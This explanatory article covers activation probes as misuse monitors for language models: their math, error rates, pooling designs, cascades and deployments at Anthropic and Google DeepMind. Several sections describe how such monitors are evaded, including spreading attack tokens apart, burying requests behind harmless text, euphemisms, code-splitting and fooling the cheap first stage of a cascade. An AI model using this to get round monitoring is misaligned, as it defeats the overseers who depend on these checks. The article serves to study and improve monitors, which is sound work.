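# Activation Probes as Security Monitors: What They Can and Cannot Guarantee

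## What is an activation probe, and what would a guarantee from one be?

An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text. It outputs a score for some property of the text or of the model's behaviour, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Researchers first built probes to study neural networks, and AI companies now also run them as security monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google DeepMind uses to catch cyberattack requests in live versions of Gemini. Anyone who relies on such a monitor will want to know how often it fails and whether its makers can rule failure out. The answers depend on what the probe computes and what its makers promise.

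### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises them. An activation is the list for one token after one layer, and in a large model it holds thousands of numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's activation into a probability for each possible next token.

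Most current language models are transformers, a design in which layers revise activations by adding to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the rule for layer ℓ, with some technical steps left out, as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

h_(ℓ−1) is the activations from the layer below. Attn is the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens. MLP is a small neural network that transforms each token's activation separately, and h′ is the running total after the attention step. Because of attention, a word's activation depends on the text before it, so "bank" has a different activation after "river" than after "savings". The activation at the end of a request is worth probing because, after several layers, it can carry information about the whole request.

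Nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers, and looking for a single "cyberattack number" usually fails. Barez and colleagues report that single units often respond strongly to several concepts that a human would consider unrelated. Many concepts do seem to correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations, and an activation lies further along that direction the more strongly the concept is present. A weighted sum of the numbers measures how far along it lies. The idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. The simplest kind of probe depends on this hypothesis, which the survey treats as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

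### Training a linear probe

Suppose a company wants a probe for cyberattack requests. Its staff collect a few thousand prompts and label each one 1 (an attack request) or 0 (harmless). They run the prompts through the language model and record the activations at a chosen layer; Kramár and colleagues use one from the middle of the model. The model itself stays frozen, meaning that nothing in this process alters it. The staff then fit a weight for every number in the activation, plus one offset. With w for the list of weights, x for the activation and b for the offset, the probe computes

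score = w·x + b  
probability = sigmoid(score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The sigmoid function squeezes any score into the range between 0 and 1. If the result exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands, x = (1.5, 0.5), and the probe has weights w = (2, −1) and offset b = −1. The weighted sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, and adding the offset gives a score of 1.5. The sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, so a monitor would raise an alarm on this prompt if its threshold were 0.5 but not if it were 0.9.

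Training sets the weights by penalising confident mistakes. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) for a prompt with label 1 and −ln(1 − p) for a prompt with label 0, where p is the probe's output. If the prompt above is an attack request, the penalty is 0.20. If it is harmless, the penalty is 1.70, and training shifts the weights to reduce it. One moderate correction (half the gradient, for readers who know the method) changes w to about (1.39, −1.20) and b to about −1.41. This lowers the prompt's score from 1.5 to 0.07, which is close to undecided. Training repeats these corrections over the whole labelled collection until the penalty stops falling. This is easy for a linear probe because, as *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) points out, the penalty is convex in the weights, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is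 only locally best.

The 0.82 is the output of a formula whose weights were fitted to the labelled collection. That output alone doesn't establish that 82 percent of the prompts that receive it are attack requests. Somebody has to check that on fresh prompts.

Real prompts have many tokens and therefore many activations, and the simplest linear probe averages its scores over all of them. Other designs combine the tokens differently or replace the weighted sum with a small neural network.

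### Measuring the errors

A monitor can miss a violation or raise an alarm over something harmless. The detection rate is the share of violations that set off an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. The invented counts below are for one probe, run at two thresholds on 100 attack requests and 10,000 harmless prompts.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Harmless prompts passed | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
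|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 200 | 9,800 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 9,980 | 70% | 0.2% |

Raising the threshold cuts the false alarms to a tenth and lets three times as many attacks through. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs by minimising a weighted mix of the two error rates, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. The table also shows that most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is small. At the lower threshold, only 2 percent of harmless prompts trigger the monitor, yet 200 of its 290 alarms are false, because harmless prompts are so much more common than attacks. In live traffic, attacks may be far rarer than one in a hundred, and an even larger share of alarms would then be false.

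Researchers often want a single number that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counting half. For example, if two violations score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless cases score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the violation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

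AUROC is useful for comparing probes but is a poor basis for trusting one. If a probe scores 1 percent of harmless prompts above every attack and the other 99 percent below every attack, its AUROC is an excellent 0.99. But a company that can tolerate false alarms on only one prompt in a thousand has to set its threshold above the scores of all the attacks, so the monitor catches none of them.

### Labels made of words

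To build a probe for cyberattacks, people describe what they want to find, people or other models label examples by that description, and training fits the probe's weights to the labels. The word "cyberattack" is never an input to the probe. *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (Mickens, 2026) calls what such a probe looks for a "linguistically-defined" feature, meaning that people first define it in human language and then look for a counterpart inside the model.

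One consequence, even when the labelling is careful, is that the investigator must decide beforehand what to look for. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, counts this among its built-in limits because it restricts the work to properties that people already suspect are relevant and have annotated data for. For example, a probe trained to detect cyberattacks gives no warning of a danger that nobody labelled.

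The human category may also not match the model's own. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, and they leave open whether people have a word for it. A network could sort its inputs by a regularity that is very important to its computation but that no short description captures. Barez and colleagues say the identification of such concepts is underexplored.

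It is also hard to draw the line between harmful and harmless requests. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as a hard test because harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable requests for defensive security work. A request to find the weak points in a login page might come from the site's owner or from an attacker, and the wording could be identical. Whoever writes the labelling instructions decides how to label such cases, and someone else might decide differently.

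### From thermometer to burglar alarm

Researchers first used probes to study what opaque systems had learned, not to secure them. Belinkov traces the method to work from 2015, in which researchers trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties of single words from the lists of numbers that represent them. Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image recognition in 2016 and compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places in a network without disturbing it. They attached linear classifiers to successive stages of ResNet-50, a well-known image model, and had each one predict what the picture showed. The classifier at the input was wrong 99 percent of the time. The error fell at almost every later stage and reached 31 percent at the last one they measured.

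For that purpose, 31 percent was a good result, because the figure described a layer and researchers wanted to see how it changed with depth. In a monitor, every error is either a missed attack or a false alarm on a customer's legitimate request. The photographs in the earlier work were also not designed to fool the probe, while some of the users watched by a misuse monitor will rewrite their prompts until one passes.

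Probes came into security work anyway, mainly because they cost less than the obvious alternative, a text monitor. This is usually a second language model that reads the conversation and gives a verdict. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of serving each request. A probe instead reuses activations the first model has already computed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) lists prompted language models and probes as two common approaches, and finds that probes can do substantially better given enough training data. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind had arrived at much the same arrangement by early 2026, in which a probe screens the traffic and a language model takes over the cases that need a closer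 look.

### Four things "the probe works" can mean

The modest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that some probe can recover it from the activations of texts that were not in its training data. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. A layer therefore never has more information about the input than the layer below it, and whatever a probe finds at layer 20 was already in the raw text. Layers can make information easier for a simple classifier to extract, but some of that happens without any learning. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before training, while all its weights were random, the random layers reduced the error from 8 percent to 2 percent. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence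 that a model has learned a concept, and even weaker evidence that the model uses it.

An accurate probe does not show that the model causally uses the information. In the earlier example of an activation with two numbers, suppose that the second tracks perfectly whether a prompt is an attack request, but the next layer reads only the first. A probe with weights (0, 1) would rank every case correctly, yet changing the second number would have no effect on the model's answer. Belinkov calls this disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of the approach, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the warning for current systems. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene by deliberately changing the activation and observing what happens to the output.

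How much this matters depends on what the monitor is for. The Gemini probes are meant to detect attack requests in the user's prompt. Whether a prompt is an attack request doesn't depend on how the model processes it, so a reliable signal in the activations is enough, even if the model doesn't use that signal. The issue is more worrying for a probe meant to detect deception by the model itself. Barez and colleagues write that researchers still need targeted interventions to find out whether such a detection is a false alarm.

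People who buy or regulate monitors will care more about error rates. A guarantee might state that the monitor misses at most 5 percent of the attack requests that reach this product in English this month, using a method that gives a true bound 95 times in 100. Establishing this requires no theory of what the model represents or uses, but it does require a stated population and a fair sample from it, and the bound gives no assurance outside that population. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalise badly to long ones. A bound established on short prompts would have remained true for those prompts while the monitor failed on long ones. Attackers make this problem worse because they choose their prompts instead of drawing them at random from last month's traffic.

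Soundness, a term from logic and program analysis, is a much stronger property. A tool that checks software for possible divisions by zero is sound if no program it passes ever divides by zero. It is complete if every alarm it raises marks a real error. (Some authors swap the two words, because they think of the tool as proving that errors exist rather than that programs are safe.) A sound tool is usually incomplete. Suppose a program computes y = z × z + 1 and then divides by y, and the tool has only the information that z lies between −10 and 10. A crude tool multiplies the ranges without accounting for the two factors being the same number. It calculates that z × z lies between −100 and 100, and so that y lies between −99 and 101. That range includes zero, so the tool raises an alarm. The alarm is false, because z × z is never negative and y is therefore at least 1. The tool is still sound,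 because the range it calculates always includes every value y can take, so it never passes a division that can fail. Rice's theorem, a classic result about what computers can decide, implies that for any non-trivial question about what programs do, no tool can be sound, complete and certain to finish on every program.

A sound monitor never misses a violation of its stated rule on any input, including ones nobody has tried. A complete monitor never raises a false alarm. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Because the sigmoid function is always greater than 0, any probe with its threshold at 0 raises an alarm on every input. Such a probe is useless, but it is sound, even for a concept that is not decodable at all. A useful guarantee has to combine soundness with a false alarm rate that people can live with.

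A sound monitor catches every violation, while one with a bounded error rate may miss a small fraction. A monitor that misses one attack in a million has an excellent error rate but is still unsound, and an attacker who finds the one prompt that gets through can send it again. Soundness also requires a rule that determines whether each case is a violation. "No program may write to this folder" is such a rule, but "No help with cyberattacks" doesn't settle whether the request about the login page is a violation, so nobody can say whether a monitor that allowed it missed one.

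Mickens argues that monitors of this kind "can never be completely sound" because a model computes with activations rather than language, so there is always a risk that a probe's output, interpreted in human terms, doesn't match what the model is doing. The opposing hope is that someone could prove mathematically that a fixed probe catches every violation by a fixed model on a set of inputs defined precisely in advance.

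## How are monitoring probes built, and what do they cost and catch in deployment?

A monitoring probe involves more than a single weighted sum. Its builders pick a layer, decide which tokens to score, sometimes transform each activation, pool the token scores into one number and set a threshold. A proof that the probe catches every violation would have to cover every step from the activations to the alarm. Pooling has caused the most trouble in practice, because a prompt can now be a million tokens long and the harmful part can be one sentence.

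### Picking a layer and the tokens

No theory identifies the best layer, so builders test several. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) settled on layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, by two OpenAI researchers, reports the best results for GPT-4o about three quarters of the way through the model's layers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoided the choice by joining the activations from every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into one list. They tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded, and more succeeded when the probe used fewer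 layers.

A probe that scores only the user's prompt can flag a request before the model answers, but it can miss requests that look harmless until the answer begins. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a question across the functions of a computer program and had the model reassemble it, and others who had the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". Their probe therefore also scores each token of the answer as the model writes it.

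This creates a problem in training. The label covers the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may start with many harmless tokens, and ordinary cross-entropy penalises the probe for giving those tokens low scores. The researchers made two changes. They averaged the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that one isolated high score counts for little, and they weighted the penalty at each position t by

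weight_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

where z_t is the averaged score at that position. Suppose a harmful exchange has just two positions, which score −3 and 3. The position at −3 gets about 0.25 percent of the weight, so training hardly corrects it. If the exchange is harmless, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the position at 3, which is the one that would have caused a false alarm.

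A much simpler option is to score only the last token, but results on how well this works conflict. The OpenAI researchers found that averaging activations over the passage was substantially worse than using the last token, while McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes did consistently poorly and averaging did well. The two groups used different models, tasks and ways of averaging, so it's hard to say which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

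### Pooling the scores

Write x_j for the activation of token j in a prompt of n tokens, and leave out the offset b. The mean-pooled linear probe computes

score = (1/n) Σ_j w·x_j

An MLP probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. With two layers, it computes

score = (1/n) Σ_j MLP(x_j), where MLP(x) = A₁·ReLU(A₂·x)

A₁ and A₂ are tables of fitted weights, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This network can express conditions that a weighted sum cannot, such as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), which grows with the gap between two numbers a and b in the activation, whichever is larger. This flexibility also makes it harder to tell whether the model already represents the label or the probe computes it.

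Both of these probes average over all tokens. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, trained a mean-pooled probe and then changed the pooling when they used it. Their exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a running score that gives recent tokens more weight, and the final score is the highest value it reaches. If s_j is the score of token j, then

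E_0 = 0, E_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·E_(j−1), score = max_j E_j

With α = 0.5, the value they chose, each token counts half as much as the one after it.

In an attention probe, training also determines how much each token counts. Kramár and colleagues first pass every activation through a small neural network, which turns x_j into a shorter list y_j. The probe has two fitted lists of weights, q and v, and computes

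score = Σ_j a_j·(v·y_j), where a_j = exp(q·y_j) / Σ_k exp(q·y_k)

The v part scores each token, and the q part sets its share of the total weight. One pair of q and v is called a head, and a probe with several heads adds up their scores. The MultiMax probe, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, drops the weights and takes the highest-scoring token for each head h:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Their rolling-mean probe is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average inside every window of w adjacent tokens, with w = 10 by default, and takes the highest. For one head and the window that ends at token t,

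m_t = Σ_j exp(q·y_j)·(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j), with j running from t − w + 1 to t

score = max_t m_t

A small example shows why the choice matters. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, ten adjacent tokens spell out an attack and score 5 each, while the other 990 score −1. The mean is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94. In a harmless prompt of the same length, one stray token scores 5 and the other 999 score −1. The table compares the two prompts, using a rolling mean without attention weights and assuming that the high-scoring tokens come well after the start.

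| Pooling | Attack prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 4.99 | 2 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 |
| Best 10-token rolling mean | 5 | −0.4 |

The mean almost erases the attack's signal, and the maximum doesn't distinguish the attack from a fluke. The rolling mean separates the two prompts best because it requires several high scores in a row, but it can therefore miss an attack whose tokens are spread out. If the same ten attack tokens were at least ten tokens apart, no window would contain more than one of them, and the attack prompt would also score −0.4.

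### Gemini and the million-token prompt

Kramár and colleagues faced this problem with real data when they built probes to catch cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their small training set of 3,175 examples contained no long prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges over a conversation. They kept the training, validation and test prompts separate and used different kinds of prompts in each. For instance, the ordinary harmless prompts were unrelated to coding in the validation set and all about coding in the test set.

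The researchers built the long test prompts by surrounding a request with whole software repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful prompts, the attack request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation set. They set thresholds by weighting missed attacks at 5, false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2.

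| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-mean attention probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
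| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean-pooled probe missed nearly every long attack, as expected from the arithmetic. The reason the attention probe failed is less obvious, since its weights are meant to pick out the important tokens. If training gave each attack token 148 times (e⁵) the weight of any other token, the ten attack tokens in the 1,000-token example would get 60 percent of the total weight, and the prompt would score 2.6. In a million-token prompt, the same ten tokens would get 0.15 percent of the weight, and the score would be −0.99.

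MultiMax has the opposite problem, because a single high-scoring token can trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million gets an extremely high score, independently of the others, a million-token prompt has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. A MultiMax variant with 20 heads flagged 82 percent of the long harmless prompts. Windows reduce this risk but do not remove it, because the rolling-mean probe still uses attention weights inside each window. A stray token with 148 times the weight of its neighbours would raise the harmless prompt's highest window score from −0.4 to 4.7. The amount of protection therefore depends on the attention weights learned in training.

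The weighted error in the table's last column can hide large differences between probes. An attention probe that misses 88 percent of long attacks scores only slightly worse than one that misses 3 percent, because the weighted error combines many kinds of prompt and puts most of the weight on false alarms. The rolling-mean probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further work, still missed 26 percent of multi-turn attacks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

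Training on long prompts also fixes the attention probe, but it raised the researchers' training costs 22-fold, and the activations for a million-token prompt exceed the training hardware's memory. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It found designs similar to MultiMax on its own, and its best probe did about as well as the rolling-mean probe.

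### When the signal is everywhere

Mean pooling can still work well when the evidence is spread over a whole conversation. This is often true of the "high-stakes" conversations that McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect, in which a model's answer or action could lead to serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. Mean pooling performed nearly as well as their best probes, which used attention or a similar weighting, while probes that relied on the highest-scoring tokens usually did worse.

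The researchers trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o. When they asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the results contained telltale words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. They discarded ambiguous examples and any that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial". They tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical records, mental health conversations and dialogues in which a model uses software tools. The mean AUROC was above 0.91, a good result for probes trained only on synthetic text.

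The best probe is less impressive as an alarm. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, it caught 43 percent of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor caught 55 percent. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, about 96 percent of the probe's alarms would be false. The test was also easier than real traffic would be, because the researchers had removed ambiguous cases from the test sets. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's judgments of what counts as high-stakes, although human annotators who checked the labels mostly agreed with them.

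The researchers also tried to fool the probe with prompts they wrote by hand. It rated a question about picking up a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after they deleted the word "emergency". Some dangerous prompts scored lower when they contained jokes, ethical language (as in a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering"), or a harmless request, such as one for a three-day plan in Barcelona, with the harmful request buried behind it. The researchers could trace one error through the formula. The v part of the attention probe gave a high score to the word "jammer", but the q part put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", so the probe didn't flag the prompt.

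Better data may fix some of this. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting significantly improved the probe, and with more of them it beat the best prompted language model. Such examples are difficult to collect when the dangerous behaviour is rare.

### Asking a question first

The OpenAI study tested two ways to improve a probe by using more computation. In prompted probing, the researchers added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and ran a linear probe on the last token. In computing an answer, the model gathers relevant information at that token. The other method used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The study's dictionary had about 512,000 entries, and the autoencoder used 64 per token. Researchers hope that single entries correspond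 to recognisable concepts. For each entry, they took its highest value in the passage, kept the 1,000 entries that differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a linear probe to those.

The comparison covered harassment, violence, film reviews and GPT-4o's wrong answers to factual questions. Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples, but autoencoder probes did about as well when examples were plentiful. Combining the two helped little. Taking the highest value of each entry helped only with the autoencoder. This makes sense if each autoencoder entry has its own meaning, because the highest value of a single raw number in an activation has no obvious interpretation.

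The gaps between methods widened when the test data differed from the training data. The researchers trained some probes on English text and tested them on other languages, and trained others on one type of conversation and tested them on another. Among probes equally accurate on familiar data, autoencoder probes did worse on unfamiliar data than plain last-token probes in two of four comparisons, while prompted probes did as well as the plain ones or better in all four. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, reports the opposite from its work with the Japanese internet company Rakuten on detecting personal data. In that work, autoencoder probes generalized from synthetic to real data better than the alternatives, and Rakuten deployed them. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, but both findings could be right for their own data.

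Well-trained probes beat simply asking GPT-4o for a verdict by the widest margin on the model's own factual errors. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes needed examples from the deployment setting to beat the best prompted model. They attribute the difference between the two results to their harder test data and their greater effort on the prompts. The OpenAI researchers concede that they did little to refine their prompts and did not let the model reason before it answered. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for content moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

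### What a probe saves

Published estimates of how much cheaper probes are than language-model monitors vary widely. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper, McKenzie and colleagues about a million times, and Goodfire 10 to 500 times. Much of the variation comes from what each group counted. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate the operations needed for a linear probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. Each number needs one multiplication and one addition, so the probe takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

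This calculation treats the activations as free, which is correct only when the company already runs the model it is monitoring. Goodfire's probes used the activations of a separate "sidecar" model, so running that model is an added cost. Prompted probing also requires extra computation, because the model has to process the added question and, in the OpenAI setup, process the reformatted passage again.

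Even a nearly free monitor is of limited use if its false alarms block customers, so companies pair probes with language models in two-stage systems called cascades. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the cost as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the fraction of harmless traffic that reaches the second stage. If the probe costs 0.1 percent as much as the large classifier, a figure they give only as an illustration, and passes on 5 percent of harmless traffic, the cascade costs 5.1 percent as much as running the large classifier on everything. In their tests on prompts about biological weapons, cascades cut costs more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. They measured accuracy only at false alarm rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, because they considered ordinary AUROC unreliable in the range that matters for a live product.

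A cascade of this kind can't catch an attack that its first stage misses. If the probe forwards 90 of 100 attacks to the classifier, and the classifier recognises 95 percent of those, the system catches about 86. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker who fools the weak monitor avoids the strong one entirely, and they had not tested their probes against people trying to do that.

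Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. A prompt passes if it scores below the lower one, the probe alone flags it if it scores above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the cases in between. Sending about 8 percent of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, and a cheaper setting beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are too wide to rank most of these settings with confidence. McKenzie and colleagues instead send the cases closest to the median probe score to the language model and average its verdict with the probe's. Half the conversations in their tests were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. In live traffic, where violations are rare, the median would fall well within the range of harmless conversations, so the language model would mostly review those.

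### What the companies run

Anthropic has published the most detail about a deployed probe system. In the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier made from a smaller Claude model also examines the exchange. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The probe's score still counts at this stage because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. In tests, the pair did better than either alone and better than two language-model classifiers together.

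The researchers tested the system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live product. Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe sent about 550 to the classifier, and the system flagged about 5 (0.05 percent) for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system added about 1 percent to computation, compared with 23.7 percent for the first version, and presents the refusal rate as a large drop from 0.38 percent. That comparison is a little generous, because the 0.38 percent comes from the original study, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured only 0.073 percent for their own version of the older design. A cascade without a probe refused even less, 0.036 percent, but needed eight times as much computation. On this evidence, the probe mainly reduced the computation needed, though testers also found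 fewer serious vulnerabilities in the version with a probe.

A refusal rate also doesn't measure how many real attacks got through, which a buyer would want to know. To count them, someone would have to find and label the attacks in a month of traffic.

By June 2026 Anthropic was using the same design against cyberattacks. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic, and a trained language model and the probe then decide together whether to block a conversation. On ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done a fair amount of work by then. These attempts are also easier to recognise than disguised requests, because the task is openly to build an exploit.

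Anthropic set a wider boundary for Fable 5 than for its other models. It calls the extra zone a "safety margin" and accepts that this margin blocks some harmless requests. Such errors are less disruptive than they used to be, because on most interfaces a flagged request goes to an older, less capable model instead of being refused. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the cybersecurity and biology safeguards as the reason the company can offer Fable 5.2 to everyone.

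The test results above informed the design of Google DeepMind's live Gemini probes. OpenAI also screens in two stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe its first stage as a fast classifier that identifies a text's topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's probe looks for the attack itself.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has had another cheap layer of monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction after each response to assess the safety of the conversation. Like a probe, this saves money by reusing work the model has already done, but it produces a written verdict. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier,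 so they leave out anything both monitors missed. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

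## Does a probe detect the concept it is named after?

People name a probe after the labels in its training data, but training puts weight on anything that predicts those labels. Suppose that one number in an activation tracks how harmful a request is, and another tracks whether it is a "how to" question. Every harmful request in the training data has the values (1, 3), and every harmless one has (0, 0), so either number alone predicts the label perfectly. A linear probe trained for long enough on such data settles on the boundary that lies as far as possible from both groups, which gives

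score = 1 × harm + 3 × phrasing − 5

The probe gives phrasing three times the weight because the two groups differ more on it. Harmful requests from this source score 5 and harmless ones score −5, so the probe makes no mistakes on test data of the same kind. But a harmless "how to" question, with values (0, 3), scores 4 and triggers the alarm. A harmful request in some other form, with values (1, 0), scores −4 and passes. Researchers call a cue like the phrasing a shortcut.

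### What a "harmful" probe learned

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes for malicious requests rely on shortcuts. For each of seven open models, they trained a probe on the last token's activation, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Each probe was more than 98 percent accurate on other prompts from the same two collections. On harmless prompts from other sources, accuracy was between 79 and 95 percent. On two other widely used sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, the best probe caught only about 30 and 43 percent, respectively, and several caught less than 3 percent.

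These are detection rates at one fixed threshold. If unfamiliar text lowers all of a probe's scores, the detection rate can fall to zero even if harmful prompts still score above harmless ones. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the probes had learned nothing about harm. Wang and colleagues ran further tests to find out what the probes had learned.

They first trained a simple classifier that uses only counts of words and short phrases. It reached between 84 and 100 percent accuracy on the familiar data, and usually more than 95 percent. A classifier can therefore score high on these datasets without a language model, although this doesn't establish that the probes relied on the same words.

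Next, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o then reworded the rewrites, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 percent of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the form of the instructions. The result on the reworded prompts gives less support for this than it seems to, because probes of the same kind also classified most of the unfamiliar harmful prompts as harmless. The probes may therefore pass unfamiliar wording whether or not it is harmful. Testing reworded harmful prompts as well would have helped to separate the two explanations. Some of the first rewrites may also have been strange text, since the researchers asked for similar-sounding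 substitutes and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example.

The second pattern was sensitivity to trigger words. The false alarm rate was 40 to 80 percent on harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. McKenzie and colleagues' probe made the same kind of error with the word "emergency".

Three of the models did much better than the probes when the researchers asked them whether a prompt was harmful, classifying at least 96.5 percent of each collection correctly, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the probes' training data contained easier ways to get the labels right.

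### Checking for shortcuts

Shortcuts also affect probes for subtler concepts. Several research groups have trained probes for "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts of similar length. She then had another model rewrite the user prompts in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe labeled 94.5 percent of these as tests, but it labeled none of the test prompts from a conversational dataset that way. Giving user prompts a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe had apparently learned the layout of a benchmark.

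An easy check is to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone, without the activations. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes for flattering or overly agreeable answers from one model, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for another. The probes may have added something, but the text alone was enough to achieve most of their performance.

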